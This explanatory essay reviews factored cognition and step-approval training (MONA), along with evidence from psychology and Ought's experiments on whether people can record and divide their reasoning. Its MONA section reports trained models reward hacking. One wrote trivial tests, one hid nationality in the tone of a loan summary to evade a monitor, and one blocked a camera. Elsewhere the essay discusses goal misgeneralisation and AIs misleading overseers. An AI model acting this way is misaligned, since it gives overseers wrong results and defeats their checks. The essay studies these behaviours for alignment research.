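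The same applies to a model that imitates people's steps. It may accurately predict a person's next sub-question using a calculation quite unlike the person's thinking, and in an unfamiliar situation the two may lead to different steps. The first premise is then true of the text the system writes, but we can infer little from it about what the network will do next.

Stuhlmüller and Byun would address this by limiting how much a network computes between readable outputs and how much unreadable memory it carries from one to the next. This would leave less capacity for extensive hidden knowledge. Byrnes is open to this argument but suspects that such a limited system could not do much useful work. Language models that write out long chains of thought may avoid this problem, if they actually rely on the written text for their reasoning.

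### Judging steps before their results

The second premise, that there is no measure of results to game, is true of step imitation. Under step approval, the model could still try to game the score it gets from an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues used MONA, their version of step approval, to test whether such a score is safer than one based on results.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacks, such as flattering a user, from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps together to get the high reward. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks even when no human could detect them. It does nothing about single-step hacks, which the researchers think are usually easier to notice and prevent.

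MONA trains an AI using only each action's immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of the action's later usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive, created by ordinary reinforcement learning, to influence later situations and rewards. The AI still has an incentive to influence the present forecast, for example by misleading the overseer.

They also prove that, with ideal training, the method can improve on imitation. If the forecast is the total reward an expert could expect to collect after the action, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can choose the best action by the expert's standards even when the expert would have chosen a worse one.

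Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards for each step, but in ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards for later steps also influenced what the agent learned to do earlier.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a function that sorted the list. This model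 scored lower on its own tests, but higher on better tests that the researchers had held back.

In the second environment, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference in the summary to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model gained one point for each decision that matched the rewarded one and lost one point for each that did not, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

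The model trained with MONA reached roughly that score, while the model with ordinary training scored well above it without triggering the monitor. The second model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Changing the nationalities greatly reduced this model's score but made little difference to the score of the one trained with MONA.

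In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. So the monitor may not explain why the model concealed what it was doing. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in data Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent with ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time and completed the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

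These results show that scoring every step is not enough to prevent reward hacking. The agents with ordinary training also received a score for each step, but they learned steps that looked acceptable and set up a high reward later. The environments are simple, though, and the researchers designed them so that multi-step hacks would appear. In the programming task, they told the model that it was a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to make a difference.

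### Where the approval comes from

MONA's nearly perfect result in Camera Dropbox depended on an approval signal that was also close to perfect. The researchers had first computed a policy that did the task as intended, then used it to judge every possible move, but an overseer has no such policy for an open-ended question.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent often failed at the task unless it could also plan a few steps ahead using the ordinary reward. If it planned too far ahead, it began to block the camera. Even with large errors, some planning distance gave good results without hacking, but the researchers had to know what hacking looked like to find that distance.

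Heath tried a more realistic overseer, made of two simple statistical models trained on examples to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath also ran most settings only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. With more training, the agent might have become more useful or started to hack.

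Letting an overseer see what happens next can improve her forecasts, but it can also undo the protection. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate, frozen copy of the model and based approval on the score of that copy's decision. The model being trained soon learned to sway the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

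Even a prediction market can lead an overseer to approve something she doesn't understand. Traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that nobody wanted the summary to score highly for that reason. The overseer would then approve the hint. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to make the forecast herself.

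### Would such a system be useful?

Byrnes agrees that this kind of training solves the problem it is designed for. Without it, an AI might improve its results by doing something slightly manipulative, and developers might unknowingly reward the manipulation. Over time, the AI might learn to seek power more boldly. Developers avoid rewarding this behaviour if they score proposals before anyone carries them out and don't let later results influence the score. The AI may still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes thinks that is much less dangerous than learning to escape human control.

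Byrnes is more worried about an AI that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its developers. Predicting a proposal's real consequences helps an AI predict whether overseers will approve it, so the AI may come to care about those consequences. Training will reinforce the AI's preferences as long as they match what overseers approve of. In an unfamiliar situation they may no longer match, and a capable AI may act on them before anyone can correct it. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA does not guarantee against it. Byrnes concedes that training on results might be even worse in this respect.

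His main objection is that the resulting system would achieve very little. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be an excellent question, but an overseer can't tell unless she knows a lot about the design so far. She would also need to recognise it as better than thousands of similar questions that lead nowhere, because the AI isn't itself aiming to make the aeroplane fly. In the extreme case, she would have to redo much of the project to judge one step.

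Proposals to gather information are especially hard to evaluate. An AI might ask to buy a $225 document on laser safety, saying it is unsure about a rule. The overseer can judge whether she would be unsure in its place, but she cannot see whether the AI is. It may already know the answer and have learned that such requests get approved.

Ought's isolated workspaces avoid part of this difficulty, because the overseer can read everything available to whoever took the step. But they do this by preventing anyone from building up the kind of understanding that made the question about bolts worth asking in Byrnes's example.

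The method loses more performance when the alternative reward is better. In Go, where the rules determine who won, giving up moves that no overseer would approve only weakens play. In the programming experiment, the reward was misleading, and MONA produced better code than ordinary training. Open-ended questions are more like the programming experiment, since their rewards usually come from fallible judges. However, Byrnes's concern about context applies fully to these questions, because many take long projects to answer. He also warns that his criticism assumes future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does over a lifetime, and may not apply to systems based on language models.

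### Human reasoning with human faults

The third premise is that a system trained on human steps would share people's uncertainty. Stuhlmüller hoped this would let developers avoid having to answer some very hard questions, such as how an AI should learn what people value or what theory of rational choice it should follow. Developers who had to build in an answer might build in a wrong one. A system that reasons as people do would be as unsure about these questions as people are, and could keep thinking about them or ask.

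However, people are often overconfident, and a model that imitates them would learn to be overconfident too. The reviewers who rated a language model's research ideas above human ones, before anyone had tried the ideas, probably endorsed the reasoning behind their ratings. Training a model on that reasoning would teach it to repeat the mistake in similar cases.

Human reasoning can also serve bad ends. Swindlers and psychopaths can reason well, so an AI that reasons like a person could be just as capable of pursuing a harmful goal. If this objection is right, developers who teach a system to reason like a person still have to make sure it uses that ability for something people want.

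Stuhlmüller answers that he wanted steps people would endorse after deliberation, not a copy of everyday human reasoning. He also wanted the steps to be helpful, cautious and open to correction. Developers can choose who records the steps and what instructions they follow. Splitting the work also limits the harm one contributor can do. For example, someone asked only how long pineapples are stored can spoil an estimate but can't do much else.

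Splitting the work can also stop well-meaning people from noticing a harmful purpose. Someone who would refuse to help plan a poisoning might answer a sub-question about how body weight changes the effect of a dose. They would endorse their own step, and so might everyone else in the tree. To prevent this, someone has to see enough of the tree to recognise its purpose, which conflicts with keeping each workspace isolated.

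Byrnes sees a better reason for optimism in imitation. If an AI were trained almost entirely by imitating human writing, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, he would mostly expect it to pursue ordinary human ends by ordinary human means, and "launching a coup against humanity is not a human-typical thing to do". This favours training an AI to imitate people's reasoning steps over training it to produce steps they approve of. But Byrnes is highly sceptical that training mostly by imitation could produce an AI powerful enough to transform the world.

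The 2018 proposal is to reach that level by repeating amplification and distillation many times, which takes the system further and further from anything a person has done. Stuhlmüller did not know whether the result would depend chaotically on how the process started, or whether all careful ways of starting it would lead to much the same result. If the process is chaotic, a bias too slight to notice in a single workspace could determine what the final system does.

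## Can people write down how they reason?

Step imitation can copy only the steps that people record. If people leave out what led them to a conclusion and later supply a plausible reason, a model trained on their records will learn how people justify conclusions rather than how they reach them. Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can report their own thinking. The accuracy of a report depends largely on when people give it and what the researcher asks.

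### Explaining a choice afterwards

In one study, passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of the 52 participants mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this and similar studies to argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements.

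People can also be unaware of what brings an idea to mind. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

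An older experiment, run by the psychologist Norman Maier in 1931, comes closer to reasoning. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Before swinging the cord, Maier had shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

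Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgement are mostly inferring a plausible cause for it. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same reasons as its participants. If reviewers' explanations of why they liked a research idea contain only what an onlooker would have guessed, a model trained on them will learn common beliefs about good ideas, but little about how the reviewers judged these ones.

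The studies have limits, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong and asked for reasons only after the judgement, though sometimes just seconds after. They acknowledged that people might do better if interrupted mid-thought or coached in observing themselves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings study are wrong about what introspection should reveal. For instance, a shopper might correctly report that one pair seemed sheerer without knowing that its position made it seem so.

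### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report what they have paid attention to but have to guess at the rest. In their model, short-term memory holds the information a person is attending to, and someone who thinks aloud puts that information into words. Someone who answers questions later has to rely on what she remembers. If she never noticed the cause of her choice, she can't remember it, so she infers one. On this account, the people in the shop gave wrong reasons because the researchers asked them about something they had never noticed.

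Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report. At the first, people speak thoughts that are already in words. At the second, they put something else, such as a mental image, into words. At the third, they have to select, infer or explain, as when a driver reports every hazard she sees or a participant gives her motives. Ericsson and Simon predict that speaking changes a person's thinking only if she has to report things she would not otherwise have attended to. Asking her to say whatever comes to mind should therefore disturb her reasoning less than asking her to justify each step.

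But the model also implies that experts may have less to report. When people repeat a task often, their thinking becomes automatic and the intermediate steps stop reaching short-term memory. An experienced reviewer who sees at once that a trial is badly designed may be unable to say how she saw it, even though developers would most like to record reasoning like hers.

*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reports a direct test of the two methods on people making decisions. People who spoke while deciding generally gave more useful reports than those who spoke afterward, with more separate statements and more about the steps leading to a choice. Fuller reports aren't necessarily more accurate, but omitted steps are also a problem if an AI is to learn by imitating them.

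Thinking aloud fell out of use in cognitive science largely because researchers had to transcribe and analyse every recording by hand. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both tasks and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment, in which 640 people played the Game of 24. Players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a player might say that eight divided by eight is one, seven minus one is six, and four times six is 24. The researchers turned each transcript into a map of the operations the player considered, including the dead ends.

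Two of the researchers mapped 50 transcripts by hand, taking an average of just over eight hours each for the full set. At that pace, mapping the whole collection would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, mapped it in under two hours for $74, although its maps agreed with the researchers' maps somewhat less than those agreed with each other. Getting people to speak was harder to automate. Software prompted anyone who fell quiet, but the researchers still discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the game.

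Thinking aloud did not seem to change the players' reasoning much. Those who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, and a smaller group who worked silently solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The players who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem, but both groups found much the same problems hard. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 94 earlier studies that also found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour, though some individual studies have found that it does.

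The recordings contained few of the steps that make up a tree of sub-questions. Only 9% of the attempts included a subgoal, such as "Can I make 12?", and 58% of the players never voiced one. They may have had subgoals without mentioning them, or they may have just tried one sum after another. A three-minute arithmetic puzzle is also much simpler than a question such as whether someone should take iron, where a person may need to read for hours and change her mind about what matters.

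### Reasoning that people would endorse

Ought wanted records of reasoning that people would endorse, not of everyday thinking, because making thinking explicit changes it.

This choice avoids part of the psychologists' dispute. When someone in a workspace asks for the population of Denmark, she is taking an action, not offering a theory about her own mind. She may have no idea why the question occurred to her, but whoever continues the work can still read it and use the answer. But a hidden influence can affect which action she takes. If she tends to favour the last of four equally good studies, the record will contain her choices but not the reason for them, and a model trained on enough of her choices may learn the same tendency.

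The choice also means that the records will not show how people normally solve problems. Scientists and doctors have often reasoned well, but they did so by thinking in their usual way, drawing on years of practice and much that they could not put into words. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they would reason well in a workspace.

Earlier AI researchers tried to build systems from explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), with disappointing results. Ought described part of its plan as "essentially trying to succeed where GOFAI failed". It thought its main advantage was that it would not have to run its very long procedures in full. This would help if the older systems failed because explicit reasoning takes too many steps, but it would help less if people cannot state the steps at all.

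### Judgements without steps

Ought's joint project with FHI tried to predict people's answers to Fermi questions and their verdicts on politicians' statements. It recorded people's conclusions but not the steps they took to reach them. Careful judgements cost more to collect than quick guesses, so in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) hoped that a model could learn mainly from the guesses, with only a few careful judgements.

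Participants gave the probability that a statement was true. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds to answer, then another minute to revise, and then three more minutes. On political statements, they had 30 seconds, then 90 more, and then six more minutes, and could search the web. The researchers collected 18,577 judgements on Fermi questions and 7,974 on political statements.

They then tried to predict the final, slow judgements. A program that always predicted 50% had a mean squared error of about 0.138, equivalent to missing by 37 percentage points. The best method missed by about 31 points on Fermi questions and 35 on political statements. It pooled other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering, so it would have had no data for a question that nobody had answered.

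Evans and colleagues blamed their data for much of this. Extra time improved people's answers less than the researchers had expected, so slow judgements were not very different from fast ones. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, so differences between people were hard to separate from noise. The dataset also had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the programs of 2018 to learn what made a question hard. A current language model would know far more about whales and politicians, but the benefit would be limited. Even an idealised program that knew every correct answer missed people's judgements by about 33 points, because people were often wrong or unsure.

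In the project's third task, researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work. This was the only one of the three tasks without an answer key, and too few volunteers took part for the results to be usable.

A probability shows very little of the thinking behind it. Two people may both answer 70%, one after multiplying three estimates and the other from a vague memory of a documentary. Evans and colleagues suggested that later work could record individual steps to capture deliberation more precisely, either by having people make their reasoning explicit or by logging their web searches.

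### Paying people to write their thoughts

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, offered $1.2 million for such records (MIRI, 2021). Its Visible Thoughts Project was to be a collection of interactive stories with the author's thoughts written out. In these stories, a player types what her character does and a "dungeon master" writes what happens next. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make the model easier to understand.

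In MIRI's sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout and asks her roommate what it was. Before writing the reply, the dungeon master notes that the roommate recognises the voice of a fire mage, does not know that the mage is fighting a zombie, and will worry about a fire. The roommate then says he hopes the mage won't set the academy on fire. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped to produce the next passage, not explanations of it. It planned to train a model to write the thoughts first and then the story from them, so that if someone edited the thoughts, the story should change to match.

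Each story was to have about 1,000 steps, with an average of 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI estimated that one story would take a skilled author two months, and that training might need 100 stories, or 30 million words and 20 years of writing. The authors would also have to be unusually good at observing their own thinking. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, much of this writing would be third-level reporting, because the format required particular kinds of thought, such as where the plot's tension lay. Authors who wrote five words of thoughts for every word of story were probably not just recording thoughts they would have had anyway.

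The first partial story to meet MIRI's standard arrived in January 2022. By March 2023 MIRI had withdrawn its prizes of $20,000 per story and was paying $10 per step for new work, or half as much for a full-length story. It closed the project in May 2024 without getting the collection it wanted. According to MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024), the project had also not found anyone to build an organisation around the work, and the field had moved on, so a collection that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be.

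Thoughts can also be generated. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to follow instructions in a simple simulated world. One part of the agent wrote a thought based on its instructions, observations and earlier thoughts, and another part used that thought to choose an action. The agent learned better than one that imitated only actions. It also did better than a version with nearly the same design but no training on thoughts, so the design alone did not explain the benefit.

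Although the subtitle of *Thought Cloning* mentions "imitating human thinking", the demonstrations came from a program that could already solve the tasks. Hu and Clune translated the program's plans into sentences, so the recorded thoughts were complete and did guide the actions. We can't assume either about a person's account of their own thinking. *Thought Cloning* is good evidence that accurate records of thinking can help a model learn, but it does not show that people can supply them.

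### Comparing human and model reasoning

Language models can now write any number of imitations of people thinking aloud, but the imitations differ from what people actually say. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) describes a test in which models read what a learner had just said while working with a tutor, then wrote the learner's next thought. The models' versions were too coherent, wordy and confident, so a developer who used them in place of human records would lose much of the hesitation and confusion of real learners.

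Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared how people and models reason. They listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards from a goal or checking a result, and looked for them in 192,709 reasoning traces from 18 models. They had only 54 human traces, from 18 people who thought aloud, and describe this data as illustrative rather than as a benchmark. The direct comparison used only 30 hand-annotated traces. Self-awareness, which here means assessing one's own knowledge and abilities, was strongly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the models'. For abstraction, the figures were 54% and 36%.

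One of the problems is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. They can't, because each domino covers one black square and one white, and the missing corners are the same colour. One person explained this in 166 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used 7,632 and repeatedly went back over the colours of the squares. The person didn't check the answer aloud but may have done so silently. The models tend to write out steps that people leave unspoken, so some of the differences may be in what they put into words rather than in how they reason.

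The much larger collection of model traces suggests that models use a narrower range of elements on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, although a wider range is associated with success. But for problems without an answer key, Kargupta and colleagues measured success by having one language model grade each answer against another model's answer, so the association may partly reflect what the grading model tends to score highly.

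On an open-ended problem, designing a reform of American healthcare payments, one participant wrote about three times as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1. The participant searched the web, found a page that listed four types of healthcare system, and ranked them against three goals. To the participant's surprise, the system in which patients pay their doctors directly ranked highest. DeepSeek-R1 listed sensible-sounding components, such as standardised payments and better fraud detection. The human trace is the better record of someone working through a problem, because it includes a search, a method and a moment of doubt. But few health economists would endorse the method, and a model trained to imitate it would learn to choose a healthcare system by adding up rough rankings based on a single web page.

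## Can difficult thinking be divided into small steps?

Even a complete record of someone's reasoning helps the 2018 proposal only if other people, or a model, can carry out the recorded steps separately. Factored cognition is the question of whether complex thinking can be split into small, mostly independent pieces that each make sense alone. Stuhlmüller asked whether, on nearly every task that matters, many people working a few minutes each could match one person working for a long time. He also asked whether, if so, adding more people would eventually beat every other systematic way of solving problems.

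Ought planned to start with tasks on which division seemed most likely to fail. People sometimes give up on a puzzle in the evening and find the solution in the shower the next day, with no idea what happened in between. An exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook is also hard to divide, because a newcomer with 15 minutes would need a written version of everything the earlier chapters teach. Stuhlmüller suggested translating the relevant pages into precise statements, so that people could later check whether one statement implies another, but he was not sure how to make this work. Weighing evidence is hard to divide for a similar reason. Someone who checks a politician's claim may change her mind slightly with each article she reads, using rules of thumb she cannot put into words. To divide this work, she would have to write down how much each article counts.

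### Judging an argument one step at a time

By 2019 Ought was dividing up the work of judging answers rather than producing them. Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method with an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. Two experts have read the article. One says the plan had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Only one of them is trying to be accurate, and the other is trying to fool a judge who has not read the article.

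The judge could ask for the best argument that the plan might have worked, and learn that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat from pykrete. The judge could then ask whether that was a strong argument, and next whether the presenters thought pykrete would work at full size. By this point the experts only have to quote the article. According to one quotation, the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The other is about pykrete being bulletproof, which doesn't answer the question. The judge can now choose correctly without understanding the whole dispute.

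Ought reported a simpler experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. The depth-1 version supported the claim with quotations from the review, and the depth-2 version supported it with several sub-claims, each with its own quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step.

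Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the other steps. Some judges estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim itself, to test whether they could guess the answer without any argument. Ought analysed 49 of these trees, 24 of which had true main claims, and collected 2,722 judgements.

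At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, Ought put them in order, took the value at a chosen percentile, and accepted the step if this value was above a chosen threshold. If any step failed, it rejected the whole claim. These were the results with the settings that worked best at each depth:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Claims accepted | True claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|
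| Claim only (depth 0) | 0.55 | 2 | 2 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 0.65 | 11 | 9 |
| Sub-claims and quotations (depth 2) | 0.69 | 11 | 10 |

An accuracy of 0.69 is a modest success, since rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. The method was much better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones. At depth 2 it accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought preferred this balance because accepting a false claim seemed worse than rejecting a true one.

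However, the accuracy figures are probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth 2, the best settings in effect used only the most sceptical judge's rating of each step, and rejected the step if that rating was below 23%. Accuracy at depth 2 was 0.59 with the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%. The results were this sensitive to the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most claims above 50%, including false ones.

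The experiment also doesn't show that longer arguments are better. With depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than with depth 1, and some of them had more text to read. Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited a small tree, which should have made the task easier than judging claims that somebody else had picked.

### Context that did not fit

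One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described the film as being about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these words could reasonably think of teenagers. Several remarks in the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. One activist, for instance, had graduated from college. But the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters, and the evidence was spread across a review of up to about 5,000.

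Ought describes the problem in terms of probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. For many of the false claims,

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Someone who has read only the quotation would think the claim more likely than not, while someone who has read everything would think it very unlikely. The judge of the high-school claim could reason well from what she had and still get it wrong, so better judges would not have solved the problem.

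In other cases, evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Four sub-claims about the reviewer's emphasis on the film's politics and excitement that the film was spreading seemed to support this. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic approach to history. No sub-claim linked the excitement to the politics, and most judges did not notice the gap. The opposing expert could not point it out either, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is absent. Ought examined nine false claims that the method had accepted when using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, judges had overlooked missing evidence.

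Some of these problems look fixable. If opponents had been allowed to write rebuttals in their own words, one could have written "one of the activists has finished college" and cited the sentence. Ought proposed this change, along with larger trees and simpler steps, but had not tried any of the three.

True claims that depend on the tone of a passage are harder to confirm with this method. One review described how a decent woman puts up with a racist at work, a driver whose truck pours out smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but none of its sentences praises the film. A larger tree could include more of these sentences, but someone would still have to read them together to feel their effect, which is the kind of judgement the method was supposed to divide into small steps.

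Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually let people check claims about whole collections of books. But it had stopped these experiments at the end of 2019, and it turned to building Elicit, at first as a tool for forecasters. Wei Dai, commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments.

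### Programming in relay

An earlier experiment had people produce answers instead of judging them. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles solved by writing code. Each person had ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans report in *solving math problems by relay* that the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

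The longest chain had 41 players. They made good progress, but an early programmer had left a mistake in one line of code, and nobody found it because that would have required understanding both the problem and a long program within ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. This participant did best when the previous players had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

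The players solved only four of the 40 problems, but many chains may have stopped too early. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans did not carefully compare the relay with people working alone, though they think inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient. The relay also differed from Ought's isolated workspaces, because everyone worked on the same growing document instead of answering separate sub-questions.

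John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in 2022, in a post he described as deliberately one-sided. He had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. Goldhaber and Evans report more mixed results, with players sometimes building quickly on each other's work. But Wentworth's argument does not depend much on the relay. He thought the result was predictable because companies had been trying to divide up intellectual work for centuries and were bad at it.

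### What companies can teach

Wentworth compares a tree of workspaces to a bureaucracy. He says most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still perform badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one person's job ends and another's begins. In his example, a business owner who doesn't know the law draws up a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract. Anyone who closed this gap could make plenty of money, but nobody has found a general way to do it.

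He accepts that some work divides well, such as making goods on a production line. But iterated amplification relies on dividing nearly everything, including sub-questions of sub-questions, and a single part that people cannot divide may make the whole process fail.

An engineer who replied to him had seen the same problem in product design. A team of ten can design something better than any of its members could, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. For example, the easiest way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and someone who knows only about the laser will not think of that. He would expect the project to collapse if a company replaced the ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time.

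In other replies, people questioned whether a tree of AI systems would resemble a company. Employees want promotions and have their own ideas about what the company should do, while copies of one model could all be trying to answer the same question. Economists usually explain firms' inefficiency by assuming that people have different interests, so removing those differences might remove much of it. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

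Wentworth was more receptive to a point about preparation. A company has to teach every employee how to divide work and write useful notes, so training costs rise with the number of staff. AI developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it in every copy of a model. He agreed that this was a real difference, and thought that if the whole approach depended on it, researchers should make testing it on people a high priority.

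The critic who raised this point had predicted, before anyone played the relay, that it would fail. He expected it to take more than 50 times as long as a person working alone on one hard problem. But he was still hopeful about much larger trees, which could use strategies that no group of volunteers could try. The experiments are hard to interpret because if a small group fails, supporters can say that the tree was too small or the participants too inexperienced, and nobody can hire enough people to find out. Wentworth objected that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so anyone who expects the opposite from very large trees needs a reason.

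Wentworth also described how a large tree could go wrong even if everyone in it meant well. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores her sub-question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear about something else. If her argument is persuasive, the person above her may pass it on, and so may the next. In a tree with billions of workspaces, there would be many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people most wanted to repeat, whether or not they were true. The film experiment could not test this, because each judge saw a single step and passed nothing on to another judge.

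### Dividing work for language models

Researchers can run far more steps with language models than volunteers would have the patience for. Some early tests show when dividing a problem into steps helps. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic expressions with brackets inside brackets. On the simplest expressions, GPT-3 was right 15% of the time when it answered directly and 66% of the time when it worked from the innermost brackets outwards, one operation at a time. On expressions with three levels of nesting, the figures were 2% and 17%.

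EleutherAI then tried mathematical word problems with five possible answers. Even with examples of worked solutions, GPT-3 got about 22% right, barely better than guessing. Brackets in an expression show which step comes next, but in a word problem someone has to notice, for instance, that distance equals speed multiplied by time. EleutherAI suggests that the worked solutions left out steps like this. Current models solve such problems easily, so the scores now matter less than the contrast between the tasks. Dividing the work helped only when the question showed how to divide it.

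Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran a more ambitious test on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and comparing its attempts. They could do this quickly without having read the book, because they could check each summary against the short section or group of summaries it came from.

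The resulting summaries were sensible, and about 5% of them matched the quality of summaries written by people. Another model that read only the summaries did well on a test of questions about books and film scripts. This is one of the best early examples of people supervising work that was too long for them to check directly. But the researchers did not have to discover how to divide the task, because a book already comes in sections. The method may also lose details that only become important later. If the last chapter reveals that a remark in the second was a lie, the model has to have included that remark in a summary before there was any sign that it mattered.

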